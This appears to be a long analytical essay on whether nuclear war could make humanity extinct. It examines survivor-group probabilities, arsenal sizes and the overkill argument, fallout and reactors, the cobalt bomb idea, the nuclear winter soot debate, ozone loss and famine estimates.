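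The second case is a nuclear war that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. Some 800 million survive at first. Rodriguez expects famine and fighting to kill hundreds of millions more, leaving between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. She thinks the survivors would last because some southern regions could still grow crops, people could fish, and the cooling would ease within ten years. She expects fallout to add to the deaths but leave large areas habitable. She calls extinction "very unlikely", which on her scale means 1% to 10%. One reader thought even 1% was too high, because 800 million is about the world population of 1750 and the survivors would know far more about farming than people did then.

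In the third case, a war with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive. Rodriguez worries that the survivors might be too scattered to form viable groups. If they lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the Earth's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. This assumes that the bands want to meet and that no sea or mountain range separates them. She thinks many would find each other at water sources, along roads and in cities, or by using fire beacons and home-made radios.

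She expects later shocks to reduce the 800,000 to tens of thousands and calls extinction "fairly unlikely". Her estimate is 10% to 20% higher for the third case than for the second, presumably in percentage points, because of the third case's extra dangers. She calls extinction "fairly likely" in one sentence of her discussion, but Shulman pointed out that this contradicts the rest of the study, and she writes "unlikely" in both her summary and her final judgement.

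Her evidence is thin, as she acknowledges. The times she lists for each question add up to between 13 and 23 hours. She spent an hour or two on conflict after the collapse in each of the first two cases, and about an hour on natural disasters in the third, using Our World in Data and expert interviews. She spent under an hour beyond her earlier reading on whether 800,000 people could feed themselves, partly on "random unvetted websites". Another reader checked her estimate that the Earth could support 10 million hunter-gatherers, and found that the work she cites gives 10 million as the actual population in 8000 BC. A second work she cites puts the number the Earth could support at 100 million.

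Better sources could change many of her figures without changing her conclusion. Even if she overestimated the number of hunter-gatherers tenfold, there would still be a million of them. Her conclusion depends much more on the assumption that each group of survivors lives or dies independently of the others.

### The arithmetic of separate groups

Suppose that *n* groups of survivors each have a probability *p* of dying out, and that what happens to one group has no bearing on the others. Everyone dies only if every group does, so

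P(extinction) = pⁿ

Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million survivors, split into groups that each have a 99% chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99 multiplied by itself 800 times, or about 0.03%. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance rises to 45%, and with 8 groups of a million it reaches 92%.

These numbers imply that survivors are safer in small groups only if we assume that a group of a million is as likely to die out as a group of 10,000. Rodriguez finds this implausible, since it would mean a 99% chance that practically nobody among a million people could find food, avoid disease and have children. If we instead treat a group of a million as 100 groups of 10,000, each with an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all 100 die out is only 37%. Using 37% for each of the eight large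 groups brings the chance of extinction back to 0.03%.

Anyone who gives a large group a 99% chance of dying out is assuming that its members would die of the same thing. That assumption might be right if they all depended on one harvest or one water supply, but it needs an argument.

In her third case, which leaves 800,000 survivors, Rodriguez estimates that a group of 10,000 has at most a 90% chance of dying out. At that rate, the chance that all 80 such groups die out is about 1 in 5,000. For groups of 100,000 her upper limit is 80%, but there would be only eight of them, so the chance of extinction is about 17%.

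The formula also helps to explain why Rodriguez puts the tipping point, where extinction becomes more likely than not, between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. If 80,000 people live in 16 groups of 5,000, each group needs a 96% chance of dying out for extinction to be as likely as not. If 8,000 people live in two groups of 4,000, a 71% chance for each is enough. At that size, a bad harvest in one group and an epidemic in the other could end the species, even if both groups were well above the minimum viable population. Rodriguez reached her range by judgement, not from the formula. The range also leaves out infrastructure damage and climate change, which would move the tipping point to a larger number of survivors.

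### A cause that reaches every group

The fates of separate groups of survivors would not be fully independent. Rodriguez notes that a nuclear winter would affect all of them to some degree, and that survivors everywhere might feel the same shock and distrust. She warns that the more the groups' fates are linked, the more her calculation understates the risk. She still thinks independence is a fairly good assumption, especially in the third case, where the groups would be small and isolated.

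The simplest correction is to add a probability *q* that a single shared cause kills every group. If it does not occur, the groups live or die separately as before. Then

P(extinction) = q + (1 − q)pⁿ

The table shows what a 5% chance of such a cause does to Rodriguez's example, with *p* still at 99%.

| Groups of survivors | People in each | Extinction if groups are independent | Extinction with a 5% chance of a shared cause |
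|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero | 5% |
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 92% | 93% |

With 800 groups, the risk rises from 0.03% to about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The risk would be almost the same if each group's chance of dying out were 90% or 50%. The 5% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured *q* and there are no past human extinctions to measure it from. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that any cause of human extinction would have to be either very improbable by historical standards or entirely unprecedented.

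A shared cause could kill everyone indirectly, by making conditions worse for every group at once. Suppose there are 800 groups, with a 20% chance of a hostile climate in which each has a 99.9% chance of dying out, and an 80% chance of a milder one in which each has a 90% chance. Each group's overall chance of dying out is about 92%, and if the groups' fates were independent, they would practically never all die out. But in the hostile climate there is a 45% chance that they all do, so the overall risk is about 9%. Uncertainty about how bad conditions would be everywhere therefore adds far more risk than the same uncertainty about each place separately.

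To kill everyone, a single catastrophe would have to reach every refuge and outlast the people inside. Many familiar disasters would not do both. Earthquakes and droughts are regional. Darkness from soot would be global, but if it lifted within ten years, groups with enough stored food or good fishing could survive it. A pathogen could travel everywhere while planes were flying, but it would spread poorly once survivors lived far apart and seldom met.

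Rodriguez grants that the surviving groups would be much more vulnerable if only one region, such as part of Australia, remained habitable, because a single shock or attack could then reach them all. Shulman expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from possible future arsenals with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of bioweapon and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Such drones would remove much of the protection that survivors get from being scattered.

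### What might make survival harder than she expects

One objection is that modern people have lost the skills they would need. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes fit, well-supplied European explorers who died in places where local people thrived. The more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died out because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. The Burke and Wills expedition failed in Australia, where local people knew how to process nardoo, a plant that otherwise deprives the body of vitamin B1.

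Rodriguez replies that survivors would have manuals, knives, lighters and fishing rods. She checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the facts that Henrich's explorers had lacked. But reading about a technique is much easier than using it while starving, so the subsistence farmers are a stronger answer. Their knowledge, though, fits the climate they have now. One reader pointed out that the crops most likely to grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter are generally planted far from there, and farmers might be unable to get the seed.

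Survivors might also avoid each other for fear of disease or attack. A band of ten could feed itself for years and still die out if its children never met anyone else to marry. Rodriguez thinks some avoidance is likely for months or years, but finds it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all keep it up for a generation, because they would gain so much from trade and shared work. Her argument is strong here, since extinction would require every group to stay isolated, and contact between two or three neighbouring bands could be enough to prevent it.

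Conflict among survivors is harder to dismiss. Sociologists who study disasters have found that people mostly cooperate afterwards, but those people could expect help. Rodriguez expects fighting over food to stop once there is enough for everyone left. Several readers doubted this, since groups also fight out of revenge, ambition or fear that a neighbour is about to strike first. Rodriguez also finds it hard to imagine that people barely able to feed themselves could use nuclear or biological weapons. One reader answered that groups might regain access to old weapons before rebuilding the laws and treaties that restrain their use.

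The same reader noticed a tension in her first case. If competition reduced four billion people to about 50 million, nearly 99% would die, close to the death rate she calls implausible in her calculation for groups. The two figures measure different things, since a group can lose 99% of its members and still survive. But it would make more sense to start the calculation from the 10 to 100 million people left after the fighting. The risk would still be small, because that is far more than the 800,000 people in her third case.

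Finally, more shocks might follow the first. Their frequency and severity are among Rodriguez's main uncertainties. Natural disasters killed over 3.5 million people in 1931, the worst year of the last century. That was just under 0.2% of humanity, but small groups without medicine or outside help would lose a larger share. If 100 isolated groups each have a 20% chance of dying out in every generation, and no new groups form, the chance that all have died out is about 1 in 80,000 after 10 generations but 88% after 30. The risk of extinction could therefore be low within the single generation Rodriguez considers and still be high over several centuries.

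The long-run figure depends on the assumption that no new groups form. Groups that do well grow, split and resettle empty land, and can replace those that die out. Rodriguez says in the interview that a population growing at 1% a year, a rate she takes as typical of early farming societies, would increase tenfold in about 240 years. If even a few groups grew that fast, the number of groups would rise and the risk would fall with each generation.

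## Could the explosions and fallout of a nuclear war kill everyone?

The blast, heat and radiation from a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within weeks. To cause extinction directly, these effects would have to reach every group of people on Earth, including those in countries that nobody attacks. Today's arsenals are much too small for that. Soot from burning cities could harm people everywhere by cooling the planet, but the evidence for that danger is different.

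### How many weapons there are

*World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. Their armed forces could use 9,745 of these, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the Cold War peak at about 70,300 warheads, in 1986. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old weapons. The number available for use has risen every year since 2017.

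The total explosive power, or yield, has also fallen. The Ban Monitor puts the combined yield of the usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) gives the Hiroshima bomb a yield of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons of TNT), which makes the total about 2,000 megatons (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons). In 1983 Martin estimated that the Soviet Union and the United States had about 11,000 megatons between them. All these figures are estimates, because most nuclear states publish little about their arsenals.

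### The overkill argument

In 1971 the Nobel Peace Prize winner Philip Noel-Baker said that the American and Soviet stockpiles were each large enough to exterminate humanity three or four times over. Claims like this seem to come from multiplying the deaths at Hiroshima. Euronews (2026) gives the two figures needed to do the same today, the 135,000 Hiroshima bombs and the 140,000 people killed by one:

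135,000 × 140,000 = 18.9 billion deaths

That is more than twice the world's population, but the calculation has two large errors in it.

Deaths do not rise in proportion to yield. Martin pointed out that a bomb 1,000 times as powerful would not have killed 1,000 times as many people at Hiroshima, but at most everyone in the city, perhaps 250,000. The area destroyed also grows more slowly than the yield. The scientists Bethe, Brown and colleagues explained in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), a radio discussion, that a bomb with 1,000 times the power destroys only 100 times the area by blast, which means that the area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. If the 9,745 usable warheads shared the yield of 135,000 Hiroshima bombs equally, each would have nearly 14 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, or about 208 kilotons, but would destroy only about 5.8 times the area.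 This correction alone reduces 18.9 billion deaths to 7.9 billion.

The other error is to assume that every bomb would explode over as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, estimates that a one-megaton warhead would knock down most houses across 155 square kilometres. By the two-thirds rule, a 208-kilotonne warhead would do so across about 54. If none of the circles overlapped, all 9,745 warheads would cover about 530,000 square kilometres, or 0.4% of the Earth's land. According to Rodriguez, 95% of people live on a tenth of the land, which works out at about 530 people per square kilometre. If the warheads fell at random across that tenth and killed everyone inside the circles, about 280 million people would die.

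An attacker who aimed only at the largest cities could kill far more, perhaps billions. But that would leave no warheads for the countryside, where most of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers live.

As bombs get bigger, the range of their heat grows faster than the range of their blast. In the 1950 discussion, Frederick Seitz said that severe flash burns reached about two-thirds of a mile at Hiroshima and would reach 20 miles from a bomb 1,000 times as powerful, covering 900 times the area. The first correction therefore hardly applies to heat. Even so, 135,000 circles with a radius of two-thirds of a mile cover only about 490,000 square kilometres, close to the figure for blast. Fires would spread beyond the circles and some people inside them would survive, so these sums give only a rough idea of how many people would be killed.

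In a real war, many warheads would be aimed at missile silos and bases, and several might hit the same target. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, from an international scientific committee, projects several hundred million deaths from blast, heat and radiation, mostly in the northern mid-latitudes. Martin's estimate of 400 to 450 million is similar. The arsenals have shrunk since then, but the world's population has nearly doubled.

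### Local and global fallout

Radiation could kill people far beyond the blast. A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into radioactive fragments, and how quickly these fall depends on the height of the explosion. An explosion that touches the ground draws up about 100,000 tonnes of dust and soil per megaton. According to SCOPE, the larger particles carry about half of the radioactivity back to the surface as local fallout, mostly within a day. If the bomb explodes well above the ground, nearly all the radioactivity comes down over weeks, months or years as global fallout.

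Local fallout can kill people hundreds of kilometres downwind. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* describes a ground-level explosion with a fission yield of one megaton in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. People 20 to 25 miles downwind would receive a lethal dose unless they found shelter within 25 minutes of the fallout beginning. People 40 to 45 miles downwind would have at most three hours to find shelter.

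The danger falls quickly, however. Martin (1982), in *The global health effects of nuclear war*, gives the usual rule that radiation drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time. As a formula,

R(t) ≈ R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and *t* is the time in hours. The rate falls to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. People in the path of local fallout would therefore need to shelter for weeks, not years. Martin notes that an ordinary basement can cut the dose by a factor of ten or more.

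Global fallout reaches much further, but most of its radioactivity decays on the way. Significant amounts of material in the upper atmosphere typically take about a year to move from the northern hemisphere to the southern, and by then the material's radioactivity is less than a hundred-thousandth of what it was an hour after the explosion.

Fallout from a nuclear war can be estimated from atmospheric bomb tests. The tests of the 1950s and early 1960s released 430 megatons, and Martin reports that they gave people in the northern hemisphere an average dose of about two millisieverts over 30 years, and people in the southern hemisphere a third of that. At the same rate, a war of 4,000 megatons would give people in the north about 20 millisieverts. The dose that kills about half of the people who receive it all at once is four to five sieverts, at least 200 times as large. Martin estimated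 that global fallout would cause 600,000 to 1.7 million extra cancer deaths over 50 years or more, and warned that this could be ten times too low or too high. Even ten times the higher figure, 17 million deaths spread over decades, would not threaten the species.

Smaller warheads have changed where the fallout would land. Their clouds don't rise as high, so more of the fallout comes down within weeks, near the latitudes of the war. This is worse for survivors in Europe, North America and Russia but better for people in the southern hemisphere. Martin found no scientific support for the scenario in the novel *On the Beach*, in which drifting fallout kills everyone.

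### How much land would be lethal?

The most alarming published figure for local fallout comes from *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), which estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would leave about 30% of the land in the northern hemisphere with enough fallout to kill any adult there. Rodriguez, who cites this estimate, put the American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, a quarter as much, and "naively" scaled the area down to 7.5%. Because the population is so concentrated, millions or even billions of people could live on that land.

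The true share could be higher or lower than 7.5%. Fallout plumes overlap where targets are close together, so later bombs add less new area, and a quarter of the bombs could contaminate more than a quarter as much land. Smaller warheads also leave more of their radioactivity near the war zone. But the lethal area depends mainly on how many bombs explode at ground level, and planners prefer air bursts against cities because the blast reaches further. A war of 2,500 megatons with few ground bursts could contaminate much less than 7.5%. The weather on the day would also affect the share.

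None of these estimates implies anything close to extinction. Even under the 30% estimate, 70% of the northern land would receive less than a lethal dose, and the south would receive almost no local fallout.

Ladish considered a harsher scenario in which attackers use ground bursts to contaminate as much land as possible. He estimates that a one-megaton ground burst would expose about 8,000 square kilometres to more than 100 rads (roughly one sievert) an hour, enough to kill most people without shelter. For 14,000 such bombs, the total is 112 million square kilometres. He compares this with 510 million square kilometres of land, but that figure is the surface area of the whole planet, including oceans. Earth has only about 149 million square kilometres of land, so the attack would cover three-quarters of it.

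His attack also uses seven times today's total yield. With 2,000 megatons, the same method gives fallout over 16 million square kilometres, about a tenth of the land. Nearly everyone lives on a tenth of the land, but to cover that tenth, attackers would have to lay out the plumes without gaps or overlaps, including in countries that have nothing to do with the war. Even then, about 400 million people live outside that area, and many of those inside could shelter until the radiation declined.

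### Reactors

Nuclear power stations could add to the fallout. There are about 440 civilian reactors, and Rodriguez thinks it very plausible that some would melt down after a large war, for example if the backup generators for their cooling pumps failed. A direct hit would be worse, because the explosion would carry the reactor's contents into the cloud. Martin explains that a one-megaton bomb gives off more radiation than a large reactor's core for the first few days, but the core is more dangerous afterwards because its long-lived materials remain. Large areas could stay highly radioactive for years.

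These areas would mostly be in the countries already at war. Reactors were concentrated in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan when Martin wrote, and Rodriguez notes that Australia has only one. She cites an estimate that the Chernobyl accident contaminated under 60,000 square miles, only a small part of it lethally. A similar accident in Australia would affect about 2% of the country. If all 440 reactors each contaminated as much land as Chernobyl did, the areas would add up to 26 million square miles, equal to nearly half the world's land. But most of that area would carry a long-term risk of cancer rather than a lethal dose, and much of it would overlap because the reactors are close together.

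### A bomb designed to kill everyone

In the radio discussion of February 1950, Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the first atomic bombs, described a weapon that would avoid the main weakness of ordinary fallout. He said neutrons from 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would make another element radioactive, and if that element was long-lived and settled over the Earth as dust within a few years, "everyone would be killed" (reproduced in Generalist Academy's *Doomsday device*, 2021). The idea became known as the cobalt bomb, because neutrons turn ordinary cobalt into a radioactive form with a half-life of about five years. That is long enough for the dust to spread around the world and outlast most shelters, but short enough for the radiation to be strong.

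Other physicists were sceptical. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported their objections that nobody knew how much continued radiation it takes to kill a person, or how hydrogen bombs would work. A better objection is the size of the weapon, since fusing 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release tens of thousands of megatons, more than ten times the combined yield of today's usable warheads. Ladish adds that such bombs would be hugely expensive and have no military purpose, which is probably why no country has deployed them in large numbers. Szilard showed that people could perhaps build a device to cause extinction, but a war fought with existing weapons would not work the same way.

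### Schell and Martin

Jonathan Schell made the best-known case for extinction from weapons that existed. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he drew on official studies and concluded that a full-scale war could conceivably kill everyone. He relied heavily on damage to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Studies in the 1970s had suggested that 10,000 megatons could halve the ozone over the northern hemisphere for a few years. Martin replied that only fireballs from explosions of about a megaton or more rise high enough to do this, and that both superpowers were switching to smaller warheads.

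Schell also considered direct killing by explosions and fallout. He calculated that 10,000 megatons spread evenly over the United States and exploded at ground level would expose every part of the country to 10,000 rads, ten times the dose that kills everyone exposed. Martin objected that many bombs would explode in the air, fallout would be uneven and buildings would protect people, so tens of millions of Americans would survive. The Soviet Union had only about 7,500 megatons and probably could not deliver half of it. Killing most people on Earth would take a similar attack on Europe, another on China and so on, and Schell did not show how anyone could carry out these attacks.

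Martin's argument is the more convincing one, and it is stronger now because the combined yield of the world's usable warheads is about a fifth of what Schell assumed would be used against one country. His argument was weaker on effects that nobody had yet noticed. Scientists raised the threat to ozone only in 1974 and the danger from smoke only in 1982, as Martin acknowledged. In 1983, Ehrlich et al. wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded", but they were considering months of cold and darkness as well as radiation. A United Nations scientific panel is now updating the assessment of what a nuclear war would do, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

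### What larger arsenals would change

Ladish estimates a less than 1% chance that a full-scale nuclear war with present arsenals would cause human extinction. This figure is a judgement, not the output of a model, and it covers every way such a war could cause extinction. He thinks nearly all of the risk comes from changes to the climate, so his figure for explosions and fallout alone would be far lower.

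He also warns that the estimate would change if countries deployed many more warheads or designed them differently. In reply, Carl Shulman calculated that if the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on their armed forces as in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear weapons, each could build 20,000 or more long-range missiles. Over a decade or so, the total could reach millions of warheads. Countries could also choose materials that produced much more radiation. Shulman still puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%.

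A million warheads of today's average size could destroy houses across 54 million square kilometres, more than a third of the Earth's land and over three times the area where nearly everyone lives. With that many warheads, the calculation that refutes the overkill argument for today's arsenals would not rule out killing almost everyone by blast alone, although the weapons would have to be aimed at targets across the whole world.

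## Could nuclear winter starve the whole species?

A nuclear war could starve people in countries that no bomb hit. Soot from burning cities might rise above the clouds, spread around the world and block sunlight for years, and crops would fail as the land cooled. Unlike lethal fallout, the darkness and cold would reach every group of survivors at about the same time, which makes nuclear winter a more plausible cause of extinction than blast or radiation.

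Extinction would still need a long chain of events. The explosions would have to set cities alight, and the fires would have to send a great deal of soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. The soot would then have to block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, and the food shortage would have to become a famine that killed everyone. Researchers have measured parts of this chain, modelled others and assumed the rest.

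The most thorough review of the chain is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. Its committee described four scenarios: a war between major powers using 2,000 warheads, a more limited exchange of 400, a regional war of 150, and a single explosion. It assumed countries would use half their stockpiles and every explosion would take place in the Northern Hemisphere. The committee left out fallout, ran no models of its own and did not connect any scenario to an outcome, so the review gives no death tolls.

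The committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Each link in this chain adds uncertainty. Suppose researchers know each of five links only to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. If the errors all point the same way, it could be off by as much as a factor of 32, which is about the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts of soot that modellers usually study.

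### From explosions to soot

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product of six quantities:

S = N × A × F × b × e × h

*N* is the number of warheads that explode over cities, *A* is the area each one burns, and *F* is the weight of fuel (anything that can burn) per unit of area. A fraction *b* of that fuel burns, a fraction *e* of the burned fuel becomes soot, and a fraction *h* of the soot rises high enough to stay up.

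Researchers most often apply this to an imagined war between India and Pakistan, in which each side explodes fifty 15-kiloton bombs over the other's cities. In the usual version, fires burn 250 million tonnes of fuel, about 11 tonnes per person in the burned areas, and 2% of it becomes soot, which makes five million tonnes, or 5 teragrams (Tg).

N is an assumption about military plans. Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests. The National Academies warn that historical city fires may be poor guides, because building materials have changed. The blast might put out some fires and leave others smouldering in the rubble. The value of *e* is mostly a guess. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of an October lecture at Stanford by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

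Most studies of a war between the United States and Russia assume 150 Tg of soot. This figure is based on 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hitting urban targets in seven countries, more than twice as many warheads as in the National Academies' largest war scenario. Scaling this down in proportion gives 68 Tg for 2,000 warheads, if all of them hit cities. The true figure could be higher, because attackers might hit the largest cities first, or much lower, because many warheads would fall on missile silos and bases.

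### Would the soot rise high enough?

Rain and contact with the ground clear soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay up for years. American university scientists, who mostly predict severe cooling, and scientists at the government's nuclear weapons laboratories disagree mainly about how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the India–Pakistan war from the fireball onwards in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The cooling was small, mattered for at most five years and was greatest in the Arctic.

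The team also tried placing 5 Tg of soot directly at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and got about the same cooling as the university groups. So the two sides broadly agree on what soot at that height would do to the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that they differ on the soot and on the kind of fire a bomb would start. The university scientists expect firestorms, in which many fires merge and drive a powerful column of hot air upwards.

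Alan Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel and too much wind, stopped too soon, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists reported more simulations with different amounts of fuel, and argued that their wind of 2.4 metres a second was light enough for a firestorm. They thought a short simulation was enough because most of the soot that could reach the upper atmosphere would come early. They accepted that the heat from condensation needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in the dense, mostly concrete cities of India and Pakistan.

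Later work suggests that firestorm smoke needs condensation to reach the stratosphere. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022), Tarshish and Romps calculated that a dry plume would have to be at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere to rise that far. In simulations, the temperature difference for dry plumes was at most about half that. A model without condensation will therefore tend to keep soot low, which supports Robock's objection. This doesn't prove the university groups right, because the clouds that lift the soot also produce rain, and the National Academies list removal by rain as a major unknown.

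Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, simulated the same 100 bombs in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) and found that the climate effect depended on how much fuel burned. When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and the climate did not change. When they burned 16 grams, and all 100 resembled the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

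The university scenario is close to Livermore's high case. If each bomb burned about 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, 250 million tonnes of fuel would come to about 19 grams per square centimetre. The most useful new evidence would therefore be a survey of how much fuel real cities contain. According to Toon's abstract, satellite measurements of buildings could help provide such a survey.

Wildfires are the best real test of how smoke behaves once it is high up. Sunlight warms the soot, which heats the surrounding air and makes the smoke rise further, a process called self-lofting. After the Australian fires of 2019–20, some of the smoke climbed to 35 kilometres, and scientists could still detect it at least 15 months later. But the largest recent wildfires put at most 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than in the India–Pakistan scenario and 7,500 times less than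 in the 150 Tg case. The university groups cite self-lofting in support of their case, while Reisner's team says that large forest fires have not noticeably cooled the planet.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the scientists split according to their employers. University scientists tend to think severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike suicidal, while laboratories that design weapons have an interest in disagreeing. These affiliations may explain which questions each side asks, but they aren't evidence of how high smoke rises. The Livermore result also complicates his account, since a weapons laboratory found cooling when it assumed enough fuel.

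The dispute is mostly about a war fought with 100 small bombs. In a war between the great powers, larger warheads would burn wider areas and make strong plumes more likely, so the Los Alamos objections do less to weaken the case for nuclear winter. Nobody has run a full set of models on such a war. The National Academies recommended comparing several models on the same scenarios, but according to Toon's abstract, no federal agency has set up a research programme. Ross expects the United Nations panel to publish its findings in 2027, and the study will be the UN's first on the subject since 1988.

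### Darkness and cold

Joshua Coupe, who led one of the simulations with 150 Tg of soot, told the magazine Eos that the average temperature falls by nearly 10°C after two or three years and the sunlight reaching the surface falls by about 75%. Rainfall drops by about 58%, and the monsoons weaken or disappear. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age.

Smaller amounts of soot have much less effect, and the effect is not always proportional to the amount. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia, using a Canadian climate model new to this purpose. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. At most 2 Tg rose higher in the 12 Tg case, compared with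 5.2 Tg in the 24 Tg case, because thicker smoke heats itself more.

Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg also more than tripled the long-term global cooling, from 0.17°C to 0.62°C averaged over years 6 to 15. In the first summer after 12 Tg, the world was slightly warmer than normal because the heated upper air radiated warmth down to the ground. The model became unstable above about 40 Tg; climate models are designed for much gentler changes than the 150 Tg case.

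*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, from the University of Exeter, describes another recent simulation, in which a small regional war cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, and Russia by around 5°C. The effects lasted about six years. The soot also carried long-lived radioactive material, about 40% of which fell in the Southern Hemisphere. This fallout matters for survivors there, although most of the radioactivity from the explosions would have decayed by then.

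The cold might also outlast the soot. The National Academies note that the oceans could stay cool for decades, and that spreading ice, which reflects sunlight, might bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. If this happened, survivors would need more than enough stored food to last until the sky cleared.

### Damage to the ozone layer

Smoke would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Martin's reply to Schell, that countries were switching to smaller bombs, doesn't apply to smoke, because small bombs can also set cities on fire.

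Two studies found that the 5 Tg war would seriously damage the ozone layer. Yook, Solomon and Stone (2026), in *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional Nuclear Conflict*, report an ozone hole over the Arctic. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, estimate that the world would lose about 12% of its ozone, roughly as much as after a war between the United States and Russia with 16 Tg of soot. The smaller war does this much damage because rising air in the tropics carries smoke higher and keeps it up for longer, as Le Page (2026) explains in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*. Ultraviolet light could increase by up to 30% even in the tropics.

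The size of the ozone loss depends a lot on the chemistry in the model. In another simulation of the 5 Tg war, which included the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, global ozone fell by about 40% in the first year. In an earlier simulation of a 150 Tg war, the loss peaked at 75% and some damage lasted 15 years. The ultraviolet index, which health agencies call extreme above 11, rose above 35 in the tropics about three years after that war and stayed there for four years.

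Ultraviolet light at this level would burn exposed skin within minutes and harm crops and sea life. People could wear protective clothing and work at dawn, so the radiation is unlikely to kill every survivor directly. The greater danger is to food, because the radiation would increase as the smoke cleared and farmers were trying to start again. It would also reach the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, where survivors would be most likely to live.

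### From failed harvests to famine

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues published the most detailed estimate of the famine in 2022. They simulated the climate effects of six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and used the results in models of crops and ocean fisheries. The crop model covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the team assumed other crops would do equally badly.

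With 5 Tg of soot, the calories from these crops fell by 7% on average over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 Tg they fell by up to 50%, and with 150 Tg by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fell less, because the sea cools more slowly than the land, but ocean fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

To estimate deaths from the harvests, Xia's team assumed that people would eat all their stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food. Within each country, as many people as possible would then get 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive on, and everyone else would get nothing. The table gives the results for the end of the second year, in a world of 6.7 billion people (the food data are from 2010), if people eat half of the grain now fed to animals.

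| Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food | Still fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
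| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

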